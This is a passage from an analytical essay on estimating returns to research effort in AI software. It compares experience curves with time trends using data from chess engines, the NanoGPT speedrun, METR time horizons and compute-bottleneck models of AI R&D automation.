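The ratio also works only once growth has settled into a steady pattern, and computer chess shows how wrong it can be before then. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers have published their test results for over a decade. Erdil and colleagues converted its gains in playing strength into software efficiency and measured effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's shared testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio is 2.4. When they fitted the whole equation to 255 observations of efficiency, they got λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, about a third of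 the simple ratio.

With those fitted values, 23% growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year (0.83 × 0.23). Stockfish improved nearly three times as fast because it had not yet settled into its long-run pace, and using the simple ratio means assuming that this temporary pace is permanent. A switch to neural networks in 2020 also caused a sudden jump in efficiency. Most estimates for AI software use the simple ratio or a single average rate of progress, and neither would show whether progress was only temporarily fast.

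### The American economy and other software

The best-known estimate of r comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). For the United States, they measured progress by total factor productivity, the output that the economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, and effort by research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Assuming λ = 1, they estimated β at 3.1, which makes r 0.32, coincidentally the same as the exponent for aircraft.

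Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the same data. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so the simple ratio of the growth rates is 0.27. Their fit of the full equation gives about 0.25, but they could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that this measure of effort has no influence on productivity (p = 0.13). Productivity and effort rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that, for telling λ and β apart, the 67 years of data are equivalent to about three. The estimate of r is therefore precise only if we already assume that research drives productivity.

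The chess data are more informative because the amount of testing rose and fell, much as uneven orders made wartime production useful for studying learning. With these data, Erdil and colleagues could reject a λ of zero (p = 0.004). They warn that some of the influence may run from progress to effort, if developers put in more effort when progress looks promising.

For four other kinds of software, the researchers had only one average rate of improvement each. They measured effort by counting the people publishing papers in the field and estimated r with Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it with data. Their initial 90% range for r was 0.03 to 37.5. One observation narrowed it to 0.8–2.4 for computer vision, where efficiency had doubled every nine months. For linear programming, a method for optimising schedules and budgets, efficiency had doubled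 only every 6.3 years, but the field had also grown slowly, so its r was about 1.1, not far below the 1.4 for computer vision.

Returns can therefore be similar in fields that progress at very different speeds, though they can also differ a great deal. Solvers for logical satisfiability problems, which search for a way to make a set of conditions true, had an r of 3.5.

Fields that hardly improve seldom appear in such lists. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a survey of all kinds of algorithms, which found that close to half of the classes had almost no gain in efficiency over several decades. If researchers kept working on those algorithms, the return was close to zero. Returns in AI software have plainly been higher, but they could fall toward zero as researchers exhaust the current methods.

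### Estimates for AI software

Eth and Davidson begin with two rates for language models. The compute needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months, which they consider too slow because it leaves out improvements made after the initial training. The cost of running a model of given quality halved about every four months, which they consider too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They take the midpoint, six months, and compare it with growth in the number of researchers. Tadepalli lists their range for r as 1 to 4. Forethought gives their range as 0.5 to 2 after an allowance for limited experiment compute.

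Forethought also reports Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They started from the figure of about 1.4 for image recognition, raised it because new software also lets AI systems do things they previously could not, and lowered it for obstacles such as limited compute. These adjustments are matters of judgement and account for much of the width of the range.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made two kinds of estimate. The first measures effort by the number of published papers. Tadepalli reports the results as 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the 90% intervals. The interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields studied include values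 well below 1.

That interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes that papers are the right measure of research effort. If efficiency tripled each year, an r of 1.89 implies that the number of language processing papers grew by a factor of roughly 1.8 a year. OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of 2.3 a year after the end of 2022. Much of the difference between this estimate and lower ones may come from its use of a slower-growing measure of effort.

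The separate estimates of λ and β also call for caution. Chan and colleagues average them over the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, the opposite of crowding. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic and attribute it to poor data. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is still reasonably accurate, which is plausible because growth rates determine the ratio much more precisely than either value alone. But a model that needs λ itself to calculate how progress responds to a sudden jump in research effort should not take it from these fits.

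Tadepalli's own estimate is newer and measures efficiency by the compute needed to run a model instead of the compute needed to train it. Once AI systems do research, the cost of running them determines how many a company can afford. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth into one figure of 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) and divides it by staff growth of 0.86 (2.4-fold a year), which gives 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

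Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimates of efficiency growth. The four estimates, used one at a time, would give values of r from 0.10 to 1.36. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of training, and it falls outside the range that Tadepalli allows for the pooled figure. Three of the four concern training, so the pooled figure is only partly a measure of running costs. The staff and efficiency figures also cover different periods. Staff growth is mostly for the years since late 2022, but the efficiency estimates include one for 2012 to 2023 and one for April 2024 to November 2025.

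Ho and Whitfill's second estimate replaces papers with what a company actually puts into research. They use OpenAI's figures from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022:

| Quantity | Growth rate (natural log) | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Spending on compute | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |

They give compute a weight of two-thirds and staff a weight of one-third, based on guesses about how companies divide their research budgets. Effort then grows at (2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. They think compute's share could be anywhere from 59% to 75%, but r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 across that range because compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates. The efficiency figure affects r much more, and it comes mainly from models trained before the period that the compute and staff figures cover.

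The next table lists the estimates. Their ranges are not strictly comparable, because those for the American economy, chess and Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, Davidson and Houlden's is based partly on judgement, and the rest are 90% intervals.

| Field and source | Measure of effort | r | Range | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy (Erdil and colleagues) | Spending divided by wages | 0.25 | 0.14–0.36 | 16% |
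| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | Tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 44% |
| Linear programming (Erdil and colleagues) | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 53% |
| Reinforcement learning (Erdil and colleagues) | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 67% |
| Satisfiability solvers (Erdil and colleagues) | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 91% |
| Computer vision (Erdil and colleagues) | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 63% |
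| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 58% |
| AI software (Davidson and Houlden) | Researchers, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 56% |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 73% |
| Language models (Tadepalli) | Staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 52% |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | Staff and compute | 0.96 | Not given | 49% |

The clustering of estimates between 1 and 1.5 is less reassuring than it looks, because the three computer vision figures rest on largely the same evidence and every language model estimate draws at least partly on the same study of models up to 2023. The two software estimates that count experiments or compute as effort, for chess and for OpenAI, are the only ones below 1.

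### What happens when an input is missing

Leaving out experiment compute does more damage than the small difference between 1.07 and 0.96 suggests. The damage appears when a forecaster uses r to predict what more research labour would achieve without more chips. Let s_L and s_E be the weights of labour and experiment compute in research effort, and g_L and g_E their growth rates. Efficiency then grows at

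g_A = r · (s_L · g_L + s_E · g_E)

A forecaster who counts only labour divides g_A by g_L and gets

apparent r = r · s_L + r · s_E · (g_E / g_L)

The first term is the true effect of adding researchers. The second is progress that compute made possible but the forecaster credited to researchers. This is Nordhaus's formula again, with compute growth as the outside progress.

Ho and Whitfill's numbers show how large the second term can be. If we counted only staff, r would be 1.1/0.85, or 1.29. The true effect of staff in the formula is 0.96 × 1/3, or 0.32, and the remaining 0.97 is due to compute. Any growth in an omitted input inflates the apparent effect of the input that remains, even if the omitted input grew more slowly. Counting only compute also overstates its effect, giving 0.85 instead of 0.64.

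Suppose automation triples the growth rate of research labour, from 0.85 to 2.55 a year, while experiment compute keeps growing at 1.3. Two estimates based on the same historical data then give different forecasts of efficiency growth once progress has settled at its new pace. The labour-only estimate gives 1.29 × 2.55 = 3.3, or 27-fold a year. The estimate that includes both labour and compute gives 0.96 × (2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 2.55) = 1.6, or about 5-fold a year.

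If experiment compute stops growing, only the labour term is left. Ho and Whitfill therefore cut all their estimates to a third, which puts them all below 1. Their estimate of 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63, and 0.96 becomes 0.32. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reduce the effect of labour by the same kind of factor. Both calculations assume that each input keeps a fixed weight however scarce it becomes relative to the other. The cut would be larger if labour were a poorer substitute for compute.

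A related error arises because part of the measured gain in efficiency comes from training runs getting bigger. Chan and colleagues point out that estimates of r from a period of rapidly growing compute are too high for this reason. The table gives r for three rates of yearly progress: a tripling, a tripling with the scale effect found by Gundlach and colleagues removed, and Anson Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain. All three rows use Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for staff and compute.

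| Yearly gain in efficiency | Apparent r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute | Return to researchers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84-fold (tripling, less the effect of larger runs) | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 3-fold | 1.29 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.71 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

The estimate in the last row is probably too high, because it includes the gains from better training data but doesn't count spending on that data as effort. But estimates that cover only initial training leave out real improvements, which Chan and colleagues give as one reason r could be higher than the published figures.

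Research outside the leading companies is missing too. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill expect that academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than those of companies, so including them would lower the growth of total effort and raise r. Accounting for outside research has the opposite effect on a forecast for a single company. If some of the company's progress came from ideas published elsewhere, its own researchers achieved less than the ratio implies, and automating their work would not speed up the outside research they rely on.

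A forecaster who expects research labour and experiment compute to grow together can reasonably start with an r of 1 and a range of 0.5 to 2. If AI adds research labour while the stock of chips stays fixed, a reasonable starting value is about 0.3, with a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.7.

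## Testing the fitted curve against a time trend on AI data

A forecaster choosing between the two rules for AI research needs a hindcast like those for solar panels and chemicals, adapted to data series that are shorter, noisier and harder to define.

### A test procedure for AI research

The forecaster should choose the measures before looking at any results, because published rates of efficiency growth differ so much that choosing among them afterwards could make either forecasting rule look more accurate. For questions about automation, the measures would be algorithmic efficiency A at one fixed training scale and cumulative research effort S, with a written rule for weighting people, AI systems and experiment compute.

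Next comes a cut-off date. Using only the data available by then, the forecaster works out the average yearly rise in log efficiency, m, and divides it by the average yearly rise in log cumulative effort to get r. If A₀ and S₀ are the latest values, the forecasts for τ years later are

time trend: ln Â = ln A₀ + mτ

experience curve: ln Â = ln A₀ + r · (ln S − ln S₀)

where S is cumulative effort at the later date. As in the earlier hindcasts, the score is the log error, here ln(Â/A). The forecaster then repeats the test from later cut-off dates and compares average squared errors at each horizon.

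The experience curve needs two scores, one using the effort that people actually went on to spend and one using a projection Ŝ made at the cut-off date. The two are linked exactly:

error with projected effort = error with known effort + r · (ln Ŝ − ln S)

The known-effort score applies to questions such as "what if research effort triples?", and the projected-effort score to questions such as "what will AI be able to do in 2029?" Even the known-effort score can make the curve look better than it is, because success attracts money, so actual later effort partly reflects the progress that the curve is supposed to predict. A third rule is also worth scoring, a compromise that treats half of the past slope as causal and continues the other half as an outside trend.

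### How large a change in effort the test needs

The number of AI researchers and the amount of compute have both risen over the past decade, and under steady growth an experience curve is equivalent to a time trend, by Sahal's identity. AI data have one advantage over factory data for telling the two apart, because fast growth makes cumulative effort more responsive to changes in spending. By Lafond and colleagues' smoothing formula, if cumulative effort triples every year, the variance in its growth is about half the variance in the growth of yearly effort. For a product whose output grows 10% a year, the equivalent ratio is about a twentieth.

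We can estimate how big a change would be enough. Suppose r is 1, cumulative effort has tripled yearly (1.10 in logs), and there are ten yearly changes of past data. Take K, the typical yearly shock to log efficiency, to be 0.4, the rough value that Farmer and Lafond's relation gives for AI software. The standard deviation of a two-year forecast from the time trend is then

0.4 × √(2 + 2²/10) = 0.62

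For the two forecasts to end up two standard deviations apart, cumulative effort would have to grow 5.6-fold a year for two years instead of threefold (annual log growth of 1.72 instead of 1.10). A modest hiring boom would not raise growth that much. Allowing for shocks that persist, as they did in Farmer and Lafond's tests, raises the required growth to about sevenfold a year, and it is higher still if only half the slope is causal.

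### The record of extrapolating in time

The best-known trend in AI forecasting is the growth of time horizons, and its rate has changed since METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised 2026 estimates, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling time of 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (7.6 months). Someone who extended the older rate for two years would have predicted a ninefold rise, while the newer rate gives a hundredfold rise. The prediction would be too low by a factor of 11, a log error of 2.4.

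METR's researchers had expected a change in this direction. In the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they judged that training models to act as agents would more likely than not raise the growth rate, though it might only give a one-time boost. They also expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, and automated research to speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours. The time trend has no inputs for these factors, so the researchers added their judgements by hand.

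Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a similar adjustment and still underestimated progress (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). On 14 January 2026, the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Steady growth from five hours to 24 would have reached 12 around the end of July. By 5 March, Cotra was guessing that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

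The 12-hour figure is weak evidence by itself, since its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5, and the high end would mean the horizon had grown 13-fold in under three months. Cotra relied more on the individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks in the test set that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. So Cotra was probably right to give up the forecast, but nobody can calculate its log error precisely, because the actual horizon is too uncertain. Any hindcast that uses recent time horizons has this problem.

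The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar break at the arrival of reasoning models. If the frontier had risen 6 points a year, as non-reasoning models did, instead of 14, it would have been 16 points lower after two years. That is a 12-fold difference in effective compute by Cunningham and colleagues' conversion. This is a reconstruction of a 2024 forecast that nobody could have made at the time, because the framework behind the index dates from 2025.

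These breaks count against the experience curve nearly as much as against the time trend. The available figures on staff and chips show no jump in research effort in 2024 big enough to explain them, so an experience curve fitted early that year would have given nearly the same forecast as the time trend and missed by nearly as much. The breaks came from a change in method, when developers began training models to reason at length, and neither rule forecasts a new method.

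### Forecasting from compute

A slowdown in inputs would separate the rules as well as a speed-up would. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make a forecast of this kind. In their model the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency follows the Jones equation with experiment compute E as the only research input. Once growth settles down, efficiency grows r times as fast as experiment compute, so

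growth of Y = γ · (growth of C + r · growth of E)

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. If training and experiment compute each keep a fixed share of the total, both grow at the same rate, and

growth of Y = γ · (1 + r) · growth of total compute

Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ(1 + r) must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, and the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to 14.

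Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI systems will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because the milestone comes later and more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period. These forecasts differ enough from the time trend to be tested against it within a decade.

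Their evidence so far tests only one part of the chain. They checked whether log horizon rises linearly with log training compute in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training method but differ in size. One common slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after they corrected for inefficient splits between model size and training text. That supports a constant γ across about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some levelling off at the top. Letting the slope decline to reflect this levelling off lengthens the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

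The check holds the algorithms fixed, so it cannot show that more research effort produces better algorithms, which remains an assumption. Whitfill and colleagues also leave out research labour, which they say rules out a software intelligence explosion. In their main model, adding a million AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips would change nothing. When they add human staff in an appendix, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Their forecast is therefore a good alternative to the time trend if chips become scarce, but a poor one if AI labour multiplies.

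They also infer algorithmic efficiency from time horizons and estimate that it grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2- to 37-fold. With efficiency figures this uncertain, an analyst would struggle to tell whether the fitted curve or the time trend forecast better.

### A small experience curve with dated records

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids much of this trouble. It is a public contest to train a small language model, originally with 124 million parameters, as quickly as possible to a fixed prediction loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text. Every run uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, so nearly all of the speed-up comes from software. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* estimates that the number of arithmetic operations fell at about the same rate as training time, so speed here is a fair proxy for algorithmic efficiency.

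*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) lists each record with its date. The first record, on 28 May 2024, was 45 minutes. The 21st, on 26 January 2025, was 2.93 minutes, and the 41st, on 24 October 2025, was 2.35 minutes. The 78th, in March 2026, was 85.6 seconds.

Earlier work on video games suggests that, for this test, experience could be measured by the number of past records. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) found that the size of each improvement in a game's world record shrinks roughly as a power of the number of records so far. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* extends the idea to AI benchmarks and estimates that about one improvement in fifty is more than ten times as large as recent ones. However, the power law was tested in the games against the assumption that the record would never change, which is a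 much weaker baseline than a time trend.

For the first 41 NanoGPT records, a straight line against the logarithm of the record count accounts for 96% of the variation in log training time. A straight line against days accounts for 69%. But neither rate was steady, as the average slopes over three periods show. (The second period starts from 3.01 minutes, the 21st record as re-timed under new rules.)

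| Period | Records | Speed-up | Days for training time to halve | Exponent on record count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 – January 2025 | 1 to 21 | 15.3-fold | 62 | 0.90 |
| January – October 2025 | 21 to 41 | 1.3-fold | 750 | 0.38 |
| October 2025 – March 2026 | 41 to 78 | 1.6-fold | 200 | 0.77 |

The pace in calendar time varied 12-fold, while the exponent varied 2.4-fold. Much of the difference comes from a lull between 26 January and 24 May 2025, when nobody set a record. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the burst that followed later that year.

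We now apply the test procedure to real data, with training time in place of efficiency. Each forecast below starts from the latest record at the cut-off and continues the average slope since the first record. To project the count, we assume that records keep arriving at their average rate so far, and we take the last target date as mid-March.

| Cut-off | Target | Actual time | Time trend | Experience curve, known count | Experience curve, projected count |
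|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2025 | Record 41, October 2025 | 141 s | 8 s | 97 s | 90 s |
| 24 October 2025 | Record 78, March 2026 | 86 s | 62 s | 84 s | 116 s |

In the first test, the time trend's forecast is too fast by a factor of 17, and the experience curve's by about 1.5. The cut-off date puts the time trend at a disadvantage, since it falls at the end of a busy autumn and just before the lull. In the second test, the experience curve is almost exactly right if the forecaster knows how many records there will be. With a projected count of 52 records instead of the actual 78, its forecast is too slow by a factor of 1.35, while the time trend's is too fast by about the same factor. The half-causal compromise would have forecast 28 seconds in the first test and 72 seconds in the second.

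The method also affects the second result. Forecasting from a least-squares line through all earlier records, as Nagy and colleagues did, gives 61 seconds for the time trend, 66 for the known count and 95 for the projected count. The projected count now does best, but only because two errors cancel. Two cut-offs are too few to settle the question, and an analyst with the full list of later records should test dozens.

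The record count has a more serious problem. A record exists only because training time has fallen, so the count uses successes to predict success and leaves out the failures, which take most of the work. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a student project that tried a couple of dozen changes to the optimiser, the network design and the training schedule. About a third failed in their first run. One eventually cut the training time from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds, which would add a single unit of experience to the count.

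### Hours instead of records

Hours of work are a better measure of effort, and METR (2026) estimated them in July. Its researchers interviewed two contributors who between them had set 25 of the 82 records. For six of these records, the two recalled spending 142 hours to cut training time by a total of 9.8%. The researchers also had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record from its code and discussion, then multiplied the estimates by 1.58 to match the contributors' recollections. This gave a total of about 1,650 hours, or about $250,000 at $150 an hour.

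Up to about the 19th record, each 1% cut in training time cost around $200 of labour, and after that around $2,500, or 16 hours. METR (2026) had offered an explanation in April, after classifying the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Only one of the first 20 was an original invention, the Muon optimiser, compared with a third of the later ones. Early contributors were mostly importing or adapting techniques that others had already developed, so their steep curve came largely from outside progress, the h in Nordhaus's equations.

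From the 19th record onwards, cumulative labour rose fivefold, from about 333 hours to 1,650, and training became 2.3 times as fast. The simple ratio of the logarithms gives an r of 0.52. Wright's law also makes a sharper prediction. If log speed rises by r for each unit of log effort, then a 1% gain costs

hours per 1% = S / (100r)

which would have climbed from about 6 hours to 32 over the period. METR found no such climb. The cost stayed near 16 hours per 1% while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, and both contributors said the same from memory. In the Jones equation that makes β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, about zero. Log speed would then rise in a straight line with hours worked, not with their logarithm, and a permanent increase in the hours worked each month would speed up progress permanently.

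I doubt that many economists would expect this to last, and METR's researchers don't either.

The evidence for a flat cost is thin because it rests on two people's memories and an AI model's guesses, which matched those memories only weakly. Wright's law could also still fit if earlier research counts as experience. If contributors drew on the equivalent of 5,000 hours of work done elsewhere before the 19th record, the relevant experience grew by only a quarter. The cost of a 1% gain should then also have risen by a quarter, which is too little for these data to detect, but r would be 3.8 instead of 0.52. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion that the total leaves out. When forecasting the effect of a jump in effort, this uncertainty about the starting stock of experience matters more than the scatter around the fitted line.

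### What agents' spending buys

A curve for automated research also has to measure human and AI effort on the same scale. METR proposes using the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and people paid the same amount would achieve equal improvement. Below that budget, the agent would achieve more. The measure works as long as agents' returns diminish faster than people's, so that their curves of improvement against spending cross.

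METR's researchers set six AI models to work on the 78th record, with budgets of up to $10,000 each over five days. They re-ran the agents' best solutions many times, because a lucky run can look like progress. The gains reported by two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared. The re-runs confirmed that Opus 4.8 had cut training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, giving expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300 respectively. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

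At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought a 4% improvement, so a forecaster who combined agents' and people's spending in one total would have expected too much improvement. The size of the error depends on the human rate, which is the least certain number in the study. If a 1% gain cost people $1,000, the expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 would drop to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400.

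The costs are not quite comparable either. Experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' spending in most runs, partly because METR's setup gave them 32 chips around the clock. The human figure leaves out computing, which came to only $3,000–4,000 for each of the two contributors across all their records. One of them said ideas were the bottleneck. The balance is very different at the frontier, where experiment compute may account for two-thirds of research spending. An exponent from the speedrun therefore shouldn't be applied to a large AI company.

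An experiment by Prime Intellect, an AI company, came closer to a sudden jump in effort. Its agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks on a related contest for better optimisers. They reached the target in 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990, but needed new human records to keep improving. To place the result on an experience curve, an analyst would have to know how many runs people had made beforehand and how much of that experience the agents could use.

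### The data that would decide

AI companies have most of what a proper test requires. Every quarter, they could use their own past methods to train models of several sizes to one fixed target. This would give dated efficiency figures without the statistical reconstruction that makes public estimates so uncertain. They would also need monthly logs of research staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, including for failed projects. Ho and Whitfill likewise complain that public measures of both inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

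The most useful records would cover AI's counterparts to wartime arms orders, such as a late chip delivery or a sudden shift of computing power to customers. Records of a large enough surge in AI labour would be even more useful, and METR's assessment of Anthropic bears on whether one has begun. Forecasters should publish their effort projections alongside their capability forecasts so that others can later compute both scores.

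An experiment would be better than waiting, but it has to start from a current record. Replaying an old contest with new AI models won't work, because their training data may include the later records. When METR started agents from the speedrun's 12th record, one wrote that it would apply known improvements, and it used ideas from later records.

Suppose several teams started from the speedrun's position in April 2026, with 1,650 hours of past effort, and worked separately for the same three months. Some teams would be randomly assigned 100 hours of labour and the others 400. The time trend predicts the same gain for both groups. With an r of 0.52 and no uncounted earlier research, the experience curve predicts log gains of about 3% for the 100-hour teams and 11% for the 400-hour teams. If each 1% gain instead takes a flat 16 hours, the gains would be about 6% and 25%. At METR's wage, ten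 teams in each group would cost $750,000 in labour.

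## Whether the slope still holds when AI does the research

All the estimates of the return to research come from years when people chose the experiments and companies kept adding chips. Automation could multiply the number of researchers without multiplying the chips, and AI would do the work instead of people. Either change could alter the slope of the experience curve, so a forecaster needs to know why it might change and in which direction.

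### How far AI labour can replace experiment compute

Ho and Whitfill gave experiment compute two-thirds of the weight in research effort and labour one-third. If those weights stay fixed, 100 times as much labour on the same chips multiplies research effort by 100^(1/3), or about 4.6. The true gain could be much larger or close to zero, depending on how well researchers can make up for scarce chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models.

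Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. (The same letter stood for a standard deviation in the error formulas.) If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ is large, the two inputs replace each other easily. When σ is zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs drivers and cars, and extra researchers without extra chips achieve nothing. The usual formula for research effort is

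R = [s_E · E^((σ−1)/σ) + s_L · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where E is experiment compute and L is labour, both relative to today's amounts, and s_E and s_L are their weights today. At σ = 1 the formula becomes E^(s_E) · L^(s_L), and the weights stay fixed. The table starts from weights of two-thirds and one-third and keeps the chips constant.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | Labour's weight after the 100-fold increase |
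|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 20 | 1,700 | 89% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 22 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The return to adding only researchers is r multiplied by labour's weight. As AI labour grows, this return rises towards r if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it falls towards zero and the experience curve flattens.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data cover staff, wages, compute and the rental price of chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu regressed the logarithm of compute per employee on the logarithm of the price of labour relative to compute, and found σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If this estimate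 is right, AI labour could replace most of the missing chips.

The other specification counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes a useful experiment must be close in size to the largest training runs, so the number a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute. Those runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose, and it rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, presumably because they couldn't do without the experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

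The same purchases support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need compute or frontier-sized experiments. I put little weight on either estimate. No company had published its research compute for each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in the size of that fraction would matter little, but holding it constant tends to push σ towards zero whatever the companies really did, because the number of frontier experiments then never changes in the data, and training compute appears on both sides of the regression. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the frontier estimate badly wrong.

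The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It dropped to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe their robustness results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies that compute eventually becomes a bottleneck. Fixed weights are still a reasonable middle assumption, with a wide range around it.

Optimists reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a team can train a test model of a given ability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many tests on the same chips. Experiment compute would in effect grow along with the software. Whitfill and Wu answer that this doesn't help if experiments have to keep up with the frontier. The same improvement also makes the best model more capable, and if researchers then need a more capable test model, they can run no more tests than before.

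The reply therefore works only if small experiments predict the results of large ones. If researchers could extrapolate reliably from a thousandth of the frontier scale, they could run 1,000 tests with the compute needed for one full-scale test. A fixed advantage like this raises the level of progress without removing the bottleneck, but AI systems that kept getting better at extrapolation would keep easing it. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases, but such runs may become less informative as the frontier scale grows.

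How much thought can replace testing also depends on whether the results for some designs help predict the results for others. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) imagines every possible design as a point on a landscape, where height represents performance. If each height is an independent random draw, past results don't help a researcher predict how the next design will perform, so only more tests will help. If the landscape has structure, a better researcher can work out which designs to test.

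At least one small area of AI research does seem to have structure. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models worked alone, without internet access, on reducing the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did best when compared over the same number of hours and over the same number of experiments. They tested borderline results more often, and returned to ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the program. They got more out of each experiment through better judgement, although these experiments were tiny by the standards of a frontier company.

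### Improvements that need larger training runs

Chips could hold back progress even if researchers could run all the experiments they wanted. Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements in method help only in large training runs, so AI researchers could invent better methods that need larger runs than the available chips allow.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model. Analysts usually assume that capability C is proportional to effective compute, C = A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. In the extreme version,

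C = min(A, T) × T

so better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Suppose that T stays at 100, in arbitrary units. As researchers raise A from 25 to 50 and then to 100, capability rises from 2,500 to 5,000 and then to 10,000. Raising A further to 200, or to a million, leaves capability at 10,000, which is T². If the company then doubles its training compute to 200, and A is already at least that high, capability jumps fourfold to 40,000.

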